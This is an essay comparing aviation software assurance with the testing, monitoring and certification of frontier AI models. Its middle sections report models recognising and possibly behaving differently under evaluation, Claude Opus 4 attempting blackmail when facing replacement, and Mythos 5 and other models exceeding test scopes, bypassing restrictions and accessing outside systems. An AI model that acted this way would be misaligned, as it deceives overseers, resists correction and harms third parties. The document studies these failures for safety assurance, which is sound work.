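Approved aircraft software has a part number, and the FAA expects there to be a way to check that number after a mechanic loads the software in the field. The developer must also protect field-loaded software against corruption and partial loading, and make sure nobody can start loading it by accident in flight.

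Before changing the software, the manufacturer's engineers do a change impact analysis to decide which verification to repeat. Suppose they want the spoiler software to wait a third of a second after touchdown instead of a fifth. They use the links between requirements, code and tests to find the few lines that apply the delay and every function that uses the same signal. They repeat the tests for those and can justify not repeating the rest. Changes to an aircraft's design are also classified as minor or major, which determines when and how closely the FAA gets involved (draft FAA guidance edited by the Aviation Suppliers Association, 2009).

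Before a manufacturer can reuse even unchanged software, engineers review its service history, resolve any problem that could affect safety in the new installation, and confirm that its assurance level is high enough. If they find nothing wrong, the original approval can carry over.

A frontier model in use combines trained weights, written instructions placed before each conversation, tools such as a web browser, and safeguards such as filters. A developer that hosts the model can change any of these overnight. It could label and archive every combination, and some developers already let customers stay on a dated version. But nobody can do a useful impact analysis of retraining, because it changes a great many weights at once and nobody can trace a weight to the behaviour it affects. The cautious course is to repeat every test, though even that can miss an important change.

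Anthropic describes such a case in a September 2026 assessment of security incidents. It had trained two versions of its model Claude Mythos 5. One was trained with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible, without trying to get around whatever blocked it. The other was trained without these exercises and was also penalised for asking unnecessary questions. This second version scored slightly worse on tests for unwanted behaviour, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Staff found the second version much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now thinks that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

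Testers sometimes leave out part of the combination on purpose. Cybersecurity tests usually run without the public version's filters, which would block the tests. It is more worrying when the filters are missing in use. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this happened on platforms where contractors rated the company's models, and Anthropic had not considered those platforms in its February risk report. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. It still raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low, and said that other unknown gaps now seemed more likely. On an aircraft, checking part numbers is meant to catch this kind of mismatch.

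### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

Many models can tell tests from real use, though not reliably. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether someone needed the result or was measuring performance. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

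The researchers then calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The results ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than their predecessors.

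Li and colleagues also summarise earlier work. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tested how well nine models could tell tests from real use in 1,000 records, and found AUROCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents' work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned being evaluated, unprompted, in up to a third of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, its published account of the model's testing, that the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. These rates are minimums for how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it.

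A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts the results only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it judges correctly nine times out of ten in both settings, it will misbehave in 0.1% of tests and 0.9% of real cases. Running more tests would measure the 0.1% more precisely, but the rate in real cases would still be nine times as high.

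There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Li and colleagues cite several experiments, including some in the system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in which researchers changed a model's safety-related behaviour by altering the internal activity that corresponds to recognising a test. In Anthropic's September assessment, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have done harm after researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer. But a model may also behave worse in a test because it concludes that nothing there is real, in which case the test overstates the danger.

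### How much the measurements can support

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results show what models can recognise, not how often they think about it unprompted. They treat the results as an upper bound, which assumes that the models answered honestly. Nobody has tested that assumption. Asking may also make a model suspicious. This doesn't change the AUROC if it raises every score equally, but it may raise some scores more than others.

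Some of the apparent skill comes from irrelevant clues. In a separate comparison of six models, all six rated records written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use. The identity of the model that wrote a record explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, when it should have explained none. The researchers calculated the range of 0.76 to 0.89 before correcting for this. They warn that such biases can be larger than the differences between the models. Their examples of real use also came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic.

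*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that the best model in Needham's study did worse than a simple human baseline. It suggests that test awareness may be a collection of loosely related phenomena, which would make any single score hard to interpret.

Tests can still find serious problems. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that audits before release can catch a model that researchers had trained to sabotage the company openly. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised an audit would be harder to catch.

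Tests that find bad behaviour can be just as hard to turn into a prediction. In simulated offices, according to The Jerusalem Post, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of scenarios, most often when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. This shows that the model could behave that way, but it doesn't give a rate for ordinary offices, because nobody knows how often an assistant there would face such a situation. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) raised a similar doubt about a scenario in which Claude defied a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive over a failed safety test. The lead researcher replied that the findings still showed serious gaps in control and accountability.

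### Why a runway finder does not raise this problem

The runway finder's only input is images. Engineers can record the images from a real approach and feed them to the frozen network on the ground, and it will produce the same outputs as it did in the air. Nothing in its training rewarded it for distinguishing a test flight from a passenger flight. It may do worse on real images than on simulated ones because the data don't fully cover its operational design domain, but engineers can check for this with the real camera.

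Programmers can also make ordinary software recognise a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software reduced emissions when it detected a laboratory test and let them rise on the road. DO-178C offers some protection against this from level C upwards, because reviewers check the source code and could not link the lines that detect a test to any legitimate requirement. Reviewers can't search a frontier model's weights for a mechanism that detects tests.

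Replaying real inputs works for a frontier model up to a point. Researchers at OpenAI took real conversations, removed the last reply and had a different model write a new one. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected how realistic the conversation seemed, even after they replaced the last nine messages. An agent is harder to test this way because its actions change what happens next. Testers have to simulate the websites, computers and colleagues it deals with, and the simulation may contain clues that the agent is being tested.

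### When the setting is not what the testers expected

Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

The most serious incident involved Mythos 5, which repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. If so, a model that correctly recognises most tests can still mistake the real world for a test.

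Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release tests did not anticipate these incidents. None of the tests had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with an exercise that had no permitted solution. The company has since added such a test, in which Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer models did better, at 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it correctly regarded at least part of the situation as fake. An automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

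Something similar happened when the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5, although the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious actions. During tests and Anthropic's own work, Claude exploited a basic software flaw, got around restrictions on data or on its own tools, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Some of these websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. Anthropic judged the impact of Claude's actions minimal.

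A tester can easily miss a hazard. On 18 July 2026, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Its job was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. That job sounds harmless to someone who hasn't thought of pages such as police forms, and nobody can assess every page on the internet in advance.

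Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal tests (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). This protects outsiders but makes the tests less like real use. Aviation avoids this conflict because a test pilot can fly the real aircraft in real weather without passengers, but AI developers have no equivalent version of the internet without other users.

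These incidents do not show how often customers would see such failures, because they happened during testing or internal use, and the cybersecurity tests ran without the usual safeguards. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in the September assessment is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack.

### Looking inside the model

If a model's behaviour in tests may be misleading, engineers could examine its internal activity. They often use a probe, a simple program trained to read one piece of information from the numbers inside the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models studied, with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) concluded from similar experiments that models may easily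 recognise current deception tests as artificial.

Engineers could use a probe to discard results from tests that the model seems to have recognised, or suppress the recognition and repeat the test to see whether the model behaves worse. Both methods would make test results more informative, but neither is close to replacing the tests. A probe with an AUROC of 0.7 ranks three in ten pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order, and suppressing one kind of internal activity may disturb others. Outside assessors usually can't try either method on the leading commercial models, because the developers keep the weights secret.

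Anthropic's investigation illustrates what such evidence can support today. In July, the company said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, after rerunning parts of the incidents and examining the models' internal activity, it regretted basing such strong claims on what the models had written. The internal evidence only "weakly" suggested that Mythos 5's statements might not match its internal state, and the company's own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. By contrast, a proof about a collision-avoidance network concerns a precisely defined output and covers every encounter in a stated range.

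### Relying on monitored service

Monitoring real use avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, and popular models accumulate use far faster than aircraft do. A service with 10 million conversations a day reaches three million in less than a day. If those three million were independent and none contained a serious failure, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that the rate of serious failures was below one in a million conversations.

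But that limit depends on someone noticing the failures. If monitoring catches one in ten, the same three million conversations support a weaker limit of one in 100,000. If nobody knows what share monitoring catches, the conversations don't support any limit.

Anthropic's search for incidents shows how difficult this is. It first scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, but missed some that should have been included. It then searched roughly 481 million records of many kinds, using simple checks for internet access to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found no further incidents as severe as the four already known. That is reassuring, but it depends on how well one model can judge another's work. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the incidents, most of the monitors caught most of the incidents, but a model's stated reasoning could mislead a monitor.

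A monitor that acts immediately can also prevent harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, much as a runtime monitor on an aircraft overrides a neural network.

Service experience is also specific to one version of a system. A retrained frontier model needs a new service history, most of which accumulates after release. Monitored service can therefore replace test results only where at least one failure would be acceptable.

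## What can frontier AI developers take from aviation?

Frontier AI developers could adopt most of aviation's working practices, at least for products with a narrow purpose, but not its failure rates in the same way, because aviation has never demonstrated those rates for software. People who want AI to learn from aviation disagree about what to copy. Some want numerical limits on failure, others want mathematical proof, and others would certify only applications in a bounded setting.

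### A numerical limit, checked from outside

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) argue that the EU AI Act and similar frameworks require risky systems to be acceptably safe but don't specify an acceptable failure rate or a way to measure it. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, ε. Testers then estimate the system's failure probability from its outputs, without access to its weights. The system passes if the upper bound on that estimate is no higher than δ.

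Their example is a camera network that detects pedestrians so that a car can brake. The test has five steps:

1. Testers draw random images in which the network correctly finds a pedestrian.
2. A program makes many slightly altered copies of each image, adding glare, scratches or sensor noise.
3. The network gives every possible answer a confidence score, and the program records the highest score for a wrong answer.
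4. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or can be rescaled to follow one, the program uses the curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would score high enough to count as a failure.
5. The program averages the results over all the images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for images it didn't sample.

On small collision-avoidance networks, where another program can count the failures exactly, the method's estimates were within 1% of the exact count and took less than 16 minutes instead of hours. A regulator could repeat the test after every update.

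The test assumes that disturbances are random, so the certificate doesn't cover attacks. It also assumes a bell curve, which often doesn't fit language models when testers change random letters to imitate typing errors. Two estimates for these errors were within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figures, even though the formal guarantee no longer applied. That accuracy is good enough for a failure rate of about 5%. But for the braking system, Levy and Perl adopt aviation's limit of one in a billion per hour, and an error of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times that limit.

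They report no measured result for the braking system, and it is hard to see how anyone could get one. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ images for a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, which would take 84,000 years to test at a million images a second. One in a billion is six standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, and a few thousand samples can't show whether the scores still follow the curve that far out. The test also starts from images the network gets right, so it doesn't cover pedestrians that the network misses without any disturbance.

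Levy and Perl present aviation as evidence that such thresholds work for complex systems. Aircraft functions do have numerical targets, but DO-178C sets none for the software. Levy and Perl's certificate would therefore require a neural network to meet a kind of threshold that no flight-control program has been shown to meet. They cite Rushby for the absence of crashes caused by certified software, but he also concluded that nobody knew exactly how well the process worked. They credit the one-in-a-billion figure to "decades of expert deliberation", though it began as a rough estimate in the 1960s.

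Their first stage is easier to defend because a public authority could decide how much harm is acceptable before anyone sees the test results, even if testers can confirm only the less demanding limits.

### Proof against a specification and a model of the world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, also want AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, but they think tests alone can't show that it does. They point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Their alternative has three parts:

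- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification rules out sequences that people could use to make pathogens, and the world model relates sequences to disease. The AI can remain a black box, because the verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it.

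Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part separately. Their levels for verifiers run from 0, which means no quantitative guarantee, to 10, which means a proof short enough for people to read and check. Strong guarantees start at level 8. These levels describe the strength of the evidence, whereas aviation's levels describe how serious a failure would be.

A proof about how a system will behave is only as reliable as the world model it uses. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a proof about *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With an error probability of 1 in 1,000 per step, this lower bound falls to about 37% over 1,000 steps. Boeing's assessment of MCAS relied on a world model of sorts, in which pilots responded within about four seconds. Even a flawless proof based on that assumption would have supported approving the same design.

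Dalrymple and colleagues have a partial answer to this. A world model can represent a person by a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe for each one. If the set had included pilots who took ten seconds to respond, the proof would have failed and exposed the problem, but somebody would have had to think of including them.

The specification gets harder to write as the system becomes more general. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler measure may work until a capable system starts optimising for it. Specifying the whole system rather than the learned part can help. For example, engineers can define a collision between a car and a pedestrian even though they can't define a pedestrian in pixels.

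The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body and Dalrymple's employer, set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to pursue this idea. ARIA originally aimed for the quantitative guarantees that people expect of "nuclear power and passenger aviation". It has since narrowed its plans and, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page, cancelled the part meant to develop a general-purpose workflow. In an interview, ARIA (2025) described a new emphasis on mathematical tools for checking software, hardware and groups of AI agents. In May 2026 it added a focus on cybersecurity, and it asked in a funding call which security-critical systems people can verify today.

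ARIA attributes the change to rapid progress in frontier AI. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* now envisages fleets of AI agents producing formally verified work at unprecedented speed. AI has become so good at formal proof that the verifier looks much more achievable than in 2024.

The other two parts have seen less progress. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn world models that tools can analyse formally. It cites early results, such as learned models with a measurable error, but presents the complete system as a vision. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that a world model that predicts accurately can still be unsafe, because an error in observation, memory or planning can lead to a dangerous decision.

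### Certifying only bounded applications

People who would certify only bounded applications believe that safety depends on both the system and the setting in which it is used, and therefore that a model with no stated use cannot be certified. Heidy Khlaaf's proposal for a declared domain is based on this idea, and EASA's draft guidance similarly covers AI built for specific jobs.

The other two groups accept much of this. Levy and Perl describe the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Khlaaf for the point that the right specification depends on context, and most of their examples are systems with one task, such as driving a car or translating code. This position also fits the aviation record best, because every learned system that has come close to approval performs a single task.

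But certifying applications does not address harm outside them. Claude Mythos 5 gained access to other organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test that involved no customer's application. If certified applications are a small share of a model's use, most of the risk may be elsewhere.

### Aviation's practices, one by one

A developer that graded rigour by severity would classify each deployment by the worst effect it permits, and someone outside the company would have to agree with the classification. A chatbot without tools and an agent that can change the company's own training system would get different grades, even if both run on the same weights. Today's capability thresholds mostly apply to the model rather than to each deployment.

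Deciding what each grade requires would be harder. *From Skepticism to Understanding*, by Daw and Holloway, explains that standards prescribe particular processes because experience has shown those processes to be sufficient. Nobody has that experience with frontier models, so regulators can't yet write an equivalent of level A's 71 objectives. For new technologies, Daw and Holloway expect applicants to propose the objectives themselves and argue for them. That is reasonable, but it lets a developer propose objectives its model already meets, so a lot depends on how well the regulator can challenge them.

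Independent verification requires no new science. The developer would need testers who don't answer to the team that trains the model, and test data that the team never sees. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same separation for aircraft, with one set of data for development, another for qualification, and no sharing between the two activities.

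The main obstacle is cost. If an AI company matched the staffing that Umer describes for flight control software, it would employ about twice as many people to check its models as to build them. It could use AI for some of the checking, but a copy of the same model wouldn't provide a good independent check, for the same reason that two airspeed units running the same program can't check each other.

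To make data traceable, a developer would record where each part of the training data came from, how it was filtered and which version of the model used it. These records would help to answer specific questions, such as whether test questions appeared in the training data, but would not show that the data are good. If auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen documents and find nothing harmful, they can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one document in 1,000 is harmful, but a collection of 10 billion could still contain up to 10 million harmful documents. Close review is more realistic for the smaller sets of examples and exercises that developers use late in training. These can matter a great deal, as the exercises that Anthropic left out of Mythos 5's training suggest.

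A declared domain requires the developer to state what the model is for, test it within that domain, and have the product stop or hand over to a person when a request falls outside it. The last step is the weakest. Paul and colleagues put an input filter in front of their network for this purpose, but they list as an open question how to define an abnormal input when the inputs are complex. Their inputs were pictures of runways, which are far less varied than requests in ordinary language.

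The last practice is to limit how critical a system's tasks can be until people have more experience with it. For instance, a developer could let a new model draft changes to a power company's software but not install them. After enough months without a serious error, it could install minor changes, and later more important ones. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a compatible measure, an approval that expires unless the system passes verification again.

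A cap limits the damage a model can do even if nobody understands the model, but it also delays the model's use in more important work. If a developer replaces its model every few months and the count of experience restarts each time, its models may never qualify for that work. Developers would be tempted to count experience with the old version towards the new one. A developer that observes the cap may also lose customers to one that doesn't, which is why aviation leaves the decision to a regulator.

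### Intent, correctness and innocuity

The Overarching Properties, the FAA-sponsored alternative to fixed objectives, are the statement of aviation assurance's goals that other industries could most easily use. Holloway's *Understanding the Overarching Properties* sets them out, but it is not official guidance. Daw and Holloway think other industries could adopt them with little change, because only a few passages mention aircraft or assurance levels. The table applies them to the adviser that picks one of 200 approved checklists and to an agent that does whatever its user asks.

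| Property | What the developer must show | Checklist adviser | Open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written description of the behaviour is correct and complete, given what people need | Specialists can state the right checklist for each fault | Possible for prohibitions and for some narrow tasks |
| Correctness | The system does what the description requires in all foreseeable conditions | Testers can measure its error rate on simulated faults | Testers can measure error rates on chosen tasks |
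| Innocuity | Anything the description doesn't call for has no unacceptable effect | Ordinary software blocks every other output | Only as far as the agent's permissions limit the harm |

Developers can partly establish intent for a frontier model. Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec describe the intended behaviour, and people can debate whether the description is right. Nobody can show that the description is complete, because it has to cover the needs of everyone the model might affect, and some of those people want opposite things.

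Checking that a system is correct requires a precise description of what it should do. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) compares an agent to a compiler. A compiler is correct if the program it produces does what the source code means, and an agent should do what its user meant. The agent's task is harder because no rules fix exactly what a request in English means. None of the existing defences the paper evaluated covers all the properties needed to ensure that an agent carries out its user's intent.

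Innocuity causes the most trouble because a frontier model can do far more than a given product needs, and nobody can identify and remove the weights responsible for the rest. Paul and colleagues had the same difficulty with a tiny network in a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. Each of three cameras feeds a network that reads 128 brightness values and estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading. They couldn't trace parts of the network to requirements, so they listed harmful behaviours instead and required either the network or the equipment that uses its output to deal with each one.

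One of those requirements is that the flight computer must announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. As worded, it would not catch two networks that make the same mistake, which could happen because some conditions affect all three cameras. At night, for example, the published network that Paul and colleagues used had an average squared error four to six times as large as in other conditions. They chose the rule as a simple illustration, and they accept that it is hard to prove that anyone has found every failure condition.

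Innocuity can also be the easiest property to show. Daw and Holloway report that, in an earlier study of a network that monitors a backup battery, engineers established innocuity but could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because they couldn't show that the data were representative enough. A battery monitor can't do much harm whatever it outputs. The developer of a frontier model would have to limit the harm it could do by restricting its permissions.

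### Waymo's service record

A developer could also skip most of this and rely on operating experience instead. The best example is Waymo, whose taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. They were in about three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, where human drivers would have had about 58.

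The company made these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that US regulators require, and other researchers can download the data. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives an outside view. The institute, which American insurers fund, counted only crashes that a human driver would probably have had to report to the police, and found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles.

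The method works here because injury crashes are common enough to count. At the human rate, a fleet would have nearly four in its first million miles. A fleet with none would need only about 800,000 miles to show with 95% confidence that it is safer than the average driver. Each crash is also limited in scale, and somebody nearly always notices it. Waiting even does harm, because human drivers go on injuring people in the meantime.

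There is much less evidence about deaths. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven far enough to detect a significant difference. Even if a fleet had no fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, we could only conclude that its rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the average death rate on American roads.

The record also applies only to conditions like those the cars have driven in. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison. It also pools the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them would weaken the statistics. To decide whether a new version is ready, Waymo relies on a safety case rather than the record. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that Waymo prepares before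 release and then checks against the crash figures.

AI developers could use service evidence in the same way for frequent, limited harms. If a model answers billing questions or fixes software bugs, its developer could publish the model's rate of serious errors per million tasks beside the rate for people doing the same work. The developer would have to find the errors itself, since a wrong answer, unlike a car collision, leaves no physical damage.

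Developers can't rely on operating experience to learn about a rare, irreversible harm. Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1% chance each year that somebody uses it to cause a pandemic. There would be about a 90% chance of no such pandemic in ten years, so a clean record would barely distinguish this model from a harmless one. The first pandemic would show that the model was dangerous, but by then millions of people might be dead. Measuring the harm per conversation doesn't help either, because one pandemic in 100 billion conversations sounds like a low rate but is still unacceptable.

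Developers could treat smaller incidents as warnings, much as aviation learns from failures that crews survive. An agent that gets around a minor restriction, for example, might later cause more serious failures. But improvement on common incidents may not carry over to rare ones. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, so anyone who had measured only the intersection crashes would have far overestimated the benefit for rear-end ones.
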